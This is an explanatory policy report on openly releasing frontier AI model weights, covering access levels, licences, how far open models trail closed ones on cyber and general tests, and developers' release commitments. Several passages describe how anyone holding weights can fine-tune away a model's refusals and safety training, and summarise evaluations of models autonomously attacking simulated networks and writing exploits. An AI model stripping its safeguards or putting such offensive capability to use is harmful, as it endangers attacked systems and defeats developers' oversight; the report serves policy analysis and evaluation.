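# Open release of frontier AI models: effects on safety, on third countries and on governance

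## What it means to release a frontier model openly

An AI language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers plus a modest amount of code to run it. Open release means putting that file on the internet, where anyone can copy it. Otherwise, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send questions to the model. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have all released strong models openly, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best ones closed. The dispute over open release is mostly about frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. It also covers future systems, because some developers have said they would publish even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual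 work.

### Weights, and what people do with them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units that pass signals to one another. Each weight sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights hold the result of that spending and can be copied for almost nothing.

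Running a trained model is called inference. The computer passes the user's text through the network to produce one more token (a word or piece of a word), then repeats the process. Anyone who has the weights, some code and enough hardware to hold them can do this without the training data or the developer's consent.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. A hospital group might fine-tune the same model on radiological images. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, including someone who wants to remove its refusals.

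Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, some of a closed model's abilities can spread even while its weights remain private. But distillation depends on a better model already existing, so it cannot by itself surpass the best one.

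### From hosted service to full open source

Open and closed are the two ends of a range, and most of the steps below come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted service | Use the model through an app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from other software, and with some models fine-tune on the developer's servers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
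| Gated weights | Download the weights after the developer approves an application | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and rebuild the model, within the licence | BLOOM |
| Full open source | Study, rebuild, change and share the model for any purpose | OLMo |

A developer can also gate a model without sharing its weights at all. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company kept from the public over cybersecurity concerns. Zhang places the decisive boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. Until then, a developer can update its filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the whole model down, but after release it can do none of these things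 to the copies other people hold.

A model is only one part of a product like ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that screens content. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has to supply the other parts or go without them.

The term "open-source" causes much confusion here. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to publish the parameters, including the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The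 developer may withhold data that cannot be shared, provided they describe it completely.

Hardly any prominent model meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and near the frontier "open-source" nearly always means open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier Mozilla count carry a licence the Initiative approves, but users cannot learn anything about the data from an approved licence on the weights. Some models are fully open, including Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes as research models. Lambert helped to build OLMo.

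How much it matters whether a developer releases the training data depends on what someone wants to do with the model. Scientists need the data to trace where a model's biases came from or to check whether test questions were in the training set, but someone who wants to remove a safeguard needs only the weights.

### Five properties, each with two sides

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw it, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate its use. These properties do not divide neatly into benefits (the first three) and risks (the last two).

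Broader access lets university laboratories, small firms and hobbyists use models they could never pay to train, and it lets more companies compete to build products. It also gives fraudsters the same access. A developer can try to limit who gets the weights, but Kapoor and colleagues consider such limits hard to enforce or verify, citing Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 as evidence.

Users who have a model's weights can fine-tune it, prune parts of it, or quantise it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. People have used this freedom to improve models in languages the original developer served badly, and also to train away safety behaviour. The difference from closed models is one of degree, since some closed developers also sell fine-tuning and researchers have used it to weaken safeguards. But those developers decide what kinds of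 change to allow.

A bank or clinic that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send client records or patient files to an outside company. But running a model locally also largely prevents the developer from monitoring its use, so a criminal gang can keep its plans private too. Some oversight may remain when people rent the hardware. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones their customers run, and could work with developers to watch for abuse. The lack of monitoring also puts open developers at a commercial disadvantage, because closed companies improve their models using user logs and feedback that open ones generally lack.

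A developer also cannot recall an open model once it is released. If a flaw turns up in a closed model, the developer can quickly fix it for everyone, but with an open model it can only publish a corrected version, which users may not adopt. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main library of open models, can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. This permanence appeals to researchers, because closed developers regularly retire old models and nobody can then repeat experiments on them.

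*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found users who wanted the two properties that worry safety researchers most. They valued that nobody could take the model back and that they could remove its restrictions, and they objected to companies deciding what counts as acceptable use. A developer that publishes weights therefore cannot provide the benefits of these properties without the risks. It can control which model it publishes and how dangerous that model would be if misused.

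### The benefits in general

Bengio and colleagues, whose survey makes no policy recommendations, list several benefits of open weights. People without the means to train a leading model can study one and build on it, and Bengio and colleagues think communities in poorer regions could otherwise be excluded from AI's benefits. Developers can adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking, and users can keep control of sensitive data. More people can test a model, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its harmful flaws and useful applications. These benefits increase when the developer also shares data, code and documentation. For models not capable enough to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues say the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

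Kapoor and colleagues add a political benefit. Open release lets many people decide what a model will and will not say, instead of leaving that decision to a single closed developer. They also expect open release to reduce the risk of a monoculture, in which thousands of products depend on one model and fail together.

The economic case for open release is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and relied instead on related evidence, including an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. That figure may not apply to open-weight models, because ordinary open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it and does not cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

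### Cases that test the definition

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The definition is short, and some recent releases strain it.

Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an 816-billion-parameter model under the company's own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it free. According to Lambert's lecture, a company that sells inference on the model needs a separate agreement once it passes a threshold of $20 million. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar clause, and the licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, requires a security review above $10 billion. Other licences prescribe branding or forbid certain uses. The models are open-weight, but none of these licences is open-source, because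 the Open Source Initiative's definition requires a licence to allow use for any purpose without permission. A licence mainly determines who has to pay and who can be sued. A large company with lawyers will probably comply, but courts have tested few of these terms, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's earlier models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

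A model is still closed while its developer has only promised to release the weights. Meta said on 10 August 2026 that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported, and released them nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. Mozilla's ranking has a separate category for such cases, "Weights promised, not shipped". This is sensible because the developer can still change its mind or change the model before the upload. Meta did change the model somewhat, giving the open version additional safety training. Mistral also announced Large 4 before publishing its weights. They were still unpublished on 17 October, as Lambert (2026) noted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, and followed later that month, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for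 its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Anyone can download Muse Spark Open, but few people own hardware that can run it. At one byte per weight, it fills about 816 gigabytes, and Meta's showcase for running it at home uses two top-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The smaller Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, needs under 20 gigabytes after compression and runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI*. The big model still counts as open, because anyone can rent a machine that holds it and several hosting companies offered it on the day of release. But renting involves a third party, which brings back some of the exposure that running the model locally was supposed to avoid.

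Stolen weights do not count as an open release, because the developer did not decide to release them. A thief can do much the same things with a model as someone who downloads an open one. Theft is in one respect worse for everyone else, because the most capable closed models are on average stronger than open ones and their developers will not have prepared them for use outside their own servers. Most of the benefits of open release are also lost, since a thief has reason to keep the copy private and no university can openly work on it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A leak to the general public is harder to classify. Once Meta's first LLaMA spread beyond its approved users, it was in practice open-weight, whatever Meta had intended. The case for keeping a model closed therefore also depends on the developer protecting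 the weights, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2026

OpenAI shaped the debate over open release in 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2, withheld the largest version for fear of misuse, and published progressively bigger versions over the next nine months. It then released no open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. In the meantime, Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, and Mistral followed in September. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Chinese developers have released most of the strongest open models since, including Kimi K3 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open brought an American company back towards the front.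 Lambert estimated that without it and the first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed.

### Third countries

In this report, a third country is any state other than the United States and China, because nearly all the developers near the frontier are American or Chinese. (In European Union law, the phrase means a state outside the Union.) The American and Chinese governments can hope to influence whether a model's weights are released, while other governments mostly have to decide how to respond after a release. Supply has become lopsided. Mozilla's figures show that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the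 ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Third countries have little else in common. France has Mistral, and a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Many other states have no developer of large models.

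## How far open models trail the closed frontier

The best closed models have stayed ahead of the best open ones on most broad tests, and researchers usually express the gap as a time lag. They choose a test, find the closed model that scored about as well as the open one, and subtract one release date from the other. If an open model from June matches a closed model from February, the lag on that test is four months. Each step involves a choice, which partly explains why estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about seven.

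### The AI Security Institute's study of cyber skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro from April and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from June.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty, which put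 it four months behind. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks on its own. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline gap of four to seven months comes from these two measurements of GLM-5.2. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

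V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range than the headline suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of cyber ability, so V4-Pro must trail the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so real costs may differ. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with an open model than with its closed match.

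AISI gives the range results less weight than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It also warns against drawing conclusions about non-cyber abilities.

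### Cyber estimates since July

The July study did not establish whether open models would catch up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April had made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. No earlier model had finished it.

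At first the gap looked wide. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards agency NIST, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test requires a model to build a working attack from a known flaw. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of 41 samples, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model at its release.

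Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in mid-August, closed much of the gap. It scored 160 on a cyber index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 from March at 157, GPT-5.5 from April at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches that figure by counting back from mid-October. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, as AISI does, would give four to five months, so the two organisations disagree less than their headlines suggest. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

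The newest figure for the lag is about five months, the time between Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model finished the hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while the abilities of open models have risen, so open models did follow the closed ones through the spring jump.

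### Estimates of general ability

On general tests the lag is usually somewhat shorter. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

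"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly on this index, while AISI found that it shrank on cyber tasks.

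Mozilla reached a similar figure, about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Closed models' task length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Open models' task length had been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Epoch found that the lag was growing slightly, which is a reason to doubt that.

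*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest general estimate, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind at its release. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026, so there is no clear trend.

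| Source | Test | Open model | Lag | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Its release |
| AISI, July | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | Its release |
| Barry, October | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Mid-October |
| AISI, December | Three new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | Release of weights |
| Epoch AI, May | General index | Best on each day | 4 months (6 if strict) | Average, January–May |
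| Mozilla, September | Length of task | Fit across models | About 4.4 months | Fit across models |
| Raschka, December | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Release of weights |
| Raschka, December | General index | Ergo | 175 days | Release of weights |

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the test, as Kimi K3 shows. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index and far behind at writing exploits, but according to Mozilla's figures it came first in a contest where developers judged website code blind. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Results can differ even between two indexes from the same firm. The software developer Simon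 Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

Public benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. Its training data may include the test questions (known as contamination), or its developer may train it on problems that closely resemble them. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder towards the public ones, so its estimate of the gap may be too low. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on benchmarks they selected, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its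 own work. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the closed ones did well on coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even there. The trial was small, but developers are unlikely to have trained their models for it.

Lags may be longer on long tasks, as they were for GLM-5.2 on the range, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 98% of the time and another 95%. If a single mistake ends the attempt, the first finishes about 52% of its runs and the second about 19%. Open models are also weaker at handling a lot of material at once. In Mozilla's figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several scattered facts in a text of a million tokens, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

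Finally, most of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, they estimate that it released Fable 114 days later. Adding 114 days would turn a lag of four months into nearly eight. This somewhat overstates the lag, since open developers also hold finished models for a while. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November.

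### What narrows the lag and what could widen it

Catching up is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance, then rivals work out how it was done and copy it. DeepSeek took about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models, but they base this on only three generations and used different benchmarks for each. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model's strength to scaling up known ingredients, such as data, architecture and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI have.

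Distillation also helps open models catch up, but perhaps unevenly. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training examples taken from Claude would contain few answers to them. AISI had switched off such filters for its tests, so its results showed abilities that ordinary customers could hardly reach. The Decoder's explanation is a guess about how Moonshot trained its model, and whether Chinese developers distil improperly is a separate dispute.

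A developer can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Training usually begins with a long phase that produces a base model. The rest is post-training, which includes practice on tasks with checkable answers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, which was released two months earlier. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". An open model's score at release is therefore a poor guide to how well it could perform a few months later, after further training by its developer or anyone else with the weights and enough computing power.

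A shortage of computing power could leave open models further behind. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train V4-Pro. It estimates that GPT-5 took about seven times as many and xAI's Grok 4 about fifty times as many, though it labels these figures speculative. Open developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier despite such differences. But future advances may depend more on scale, and knowing a method is of little use to a developer without the computing power to run it.

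The lag could also grow if closed developers withheld their best models, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. The published estimates might miss this growth. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results. If the strongest closed models were missing from it, open models would appear to be catching up while the real gap grew.

Companies that release open models can also decide to keep models closed. Alibaba has opened many models, but Epoch's records list its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a programming interface. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed when it released Muse Spark Open. Only a few companies produce the strongest open models. If they all stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a day every day, even if their private models kept improving.

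### The lag as time to prepare

The lag gives governments and companies time to prepare before a capability circulates without its developer's controls. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similarly capable models. Fasano and colleagues, who published their analysis through Anthropic, consider GLM-5.3 such a model, which would make the head start about four months. Epoch's scores place GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, so the head start may have been a little longer. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and get users to install it.

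Governments planning around the lag should measure it with the test closest to the harm they worry about. An average across coding, mathematics and office work is a poor guide to when an open model will be able to break into a hospital network. Planning for the short end of the range is also safer, because a four-month lag leaves too little time to draft and pass a law after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. Governments would have to arrange funding for defenders and set rules on who gets early access before that ability appears.

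People with modest hardware wait longer for frontier performance. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched it within a year. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can rent servers and use a large open model on the day of its release, while someone with a gaming computer may have to wait several more months for a smaller model that performs as well.

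## Which developers have said they will open their most capable systems

Open models will stay within months of the frontier only if a few companies keep publishing strong ones. DeepSeek comes closest to promising unconditionally to open its best system. Meta initially made openness conditional on passing safety tests, and now also keeps its best model closed. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have likewise sold access to stronger models than the ones they released openly, and Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private.

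### Meta's changes of course

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". That April, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities became qualitatively different and release no longer seemed responsible.

In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg also argued that giving away the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, as it would a closed developer's, because Meta did not depend on selling access to models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (2025) contrasts that argument with Meta's later spending. In June 2025 the company invested $14.3 billion in the data firm Scale AI, hired Scale's founder and put Meta's AI work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence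 Labs.

A month later Zuckerberg was more guarded, saying that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta announced the new unit's first model on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*. It declined to release the model's weights, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

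Four months after that, on 10 August, Zuckerberg published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that superintelligence is safest when many people hold it. In it he promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The company published Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark, the same day. Meta also said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

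Meta kept that promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. Developers also got tools for fine-tuning the model and for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). But three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two better models, built on larger bases, which customers could reach only through Meta's own services. The same announcement compares one of them with Muse Spark 1.3, so the version Meta opened was already no longer the newest Muse Spark.

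TMTPost's *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿* (2026) took the launch to mean that Meta no longer puts open models first. Zuckerberg had already hinted at this in his August essay, where he wrote that AI companies copy one another's advances within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Anyone who believes that has a reason to wait at least two months before opening a leading model. Zuckerberg's case for spreading superintelligence doesn't strictly require open weights either, because a free app on Meta's servers would also give billions of people access to the technology.

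The essay also says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release, although it had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights. Having directors who can reject a release is an improvement on a chief executive deciding alone, but how much of one is uncertain, because Zuckerberg's shares carry most of the votes that elect the directors.

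### DeepSeek's near-unconditional promise

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company would not go closed. He discussed the subject again at a meeting with investors in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces it with a warning that software had transcribed and tidied the recording without separating the speakers, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Li and Wen (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript's contents.

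It is therefore unclear how firm the promise is. According to Huxiu's summary, DeepSeek will also open its strongest future models. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports this only as "likely". Either way, the commitment seems to carry no safety condition. Li and Wen sort Liang's talk into ten themes, none of which is safety.

Liang expects AI to advance from today's agents to models that keep learning after release, and then to models that develop their own successors. If DeepSeek reached that last stage and kept its promise to open its most capable systems, it would publish a system able to improve itself.

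DeepSeek has recently acted in line with its promise. In September 2026 it published V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026). It announced at the same time that it would retire its previous flagship, V4-Pro, and send that model's traffic to V4.1-Flash (PyTorchKR, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Anyone could therefore download DeepSeek's main commercial model. In October the company also open-sourced DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, said the aim was to make AGI arrive sooner (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*).

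However, DeepSeek has never had to decide whether to release the world's best model, and a company gives up less by releasing a model when a rival already sells a stronger one. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest models, even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan it was raising. Liang estimated that those models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese models. Training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting chips for research.

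### Developers that open some models and sell others

The other Chinese developers' past releases are a better guide to their plans than their statements. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) published GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay. Liang told the investors that Zhipu's openness felt forced, whereas DeepSeek's was "our original intention". A competitor's remark is weak evidence about Zhipu's motives, but the distinction matters because a company that opens its models for lack of a better way to win customers may stop once it has them.

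Moonshot has opened its best recent models and still earns some money from them. It sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for some weeks before opening it, and it requires large companies that host Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company had chosen an open route for its Qwen models and wanted them to become the Android of the AI era. He also named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. But Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, much as Google publishes the core of Android but keeps many of the apps and services that run on it proprietary.

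Mistral became known for its open models in 2023, then kept the first Mistral Large closed in February 2024. It has since released both open and closed models, and its decision to publish Large 4 is weak evidence of what it would do with a much stronger successor.

Amazon published Ergo but has sold its Nova models only as a service. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models with much of their training data, which is more than most open-weight developers release. These releases do not commit either company to opening AGI.

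OpenAI is the clearest example of a company whose open models are well behind its best. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. That July he postponed the planned open model for more safety tests, saying that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released the open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later.

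### The case for staying closed

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. According to eWeek, it does not ask governments to ban open-weight models but argues that more capable releases should face stronger safety testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the open-or-closed question a red herring in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He argued that a rival model's quality is what matters for competition, and that somebody still has to pay for the servers that run a large model.

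Google DeepMind publishes a family of small models, Gemma, and keeps the larger Gemini models closed. In a 2024 podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described open release as a one-way door because the developer can no longer cut off people who misuse the model. He objected to opening frontier models before anyone knows what they can do, but not to open release in general, and Google has a long record of publishing research and software.

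The table sorts the clearer cases.

| Developer | Policy or practice | Condition | What it keeps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Expects to keep its most advanced models open | None reported | No stronger model on sale when it opened V4.1-Flash |
| Meta | Opens "some" models | Safety criteria that its board approves | Muse Wonder |
| Alibaba | "Open route" for Qwen | None stated | Some of its largest models |
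| OpenAI | Has opened gpt-oss | Safety tests before release | Its frontier models |
| Google DeepMind | Opens Gemma | Stays behind the frontier | Gemini |
| Anthropic | Opens no Claude weights | – | All Claude models |

### What a company gains by giving a model away

Some companies profit from what people buy alongside a model. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips, which Nvidia makes, or rented servers, which Amazon and Alibaba supply. Free models increase demand for both. They also lower the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, but companies that earn their money from other products or services lose nothing from this.

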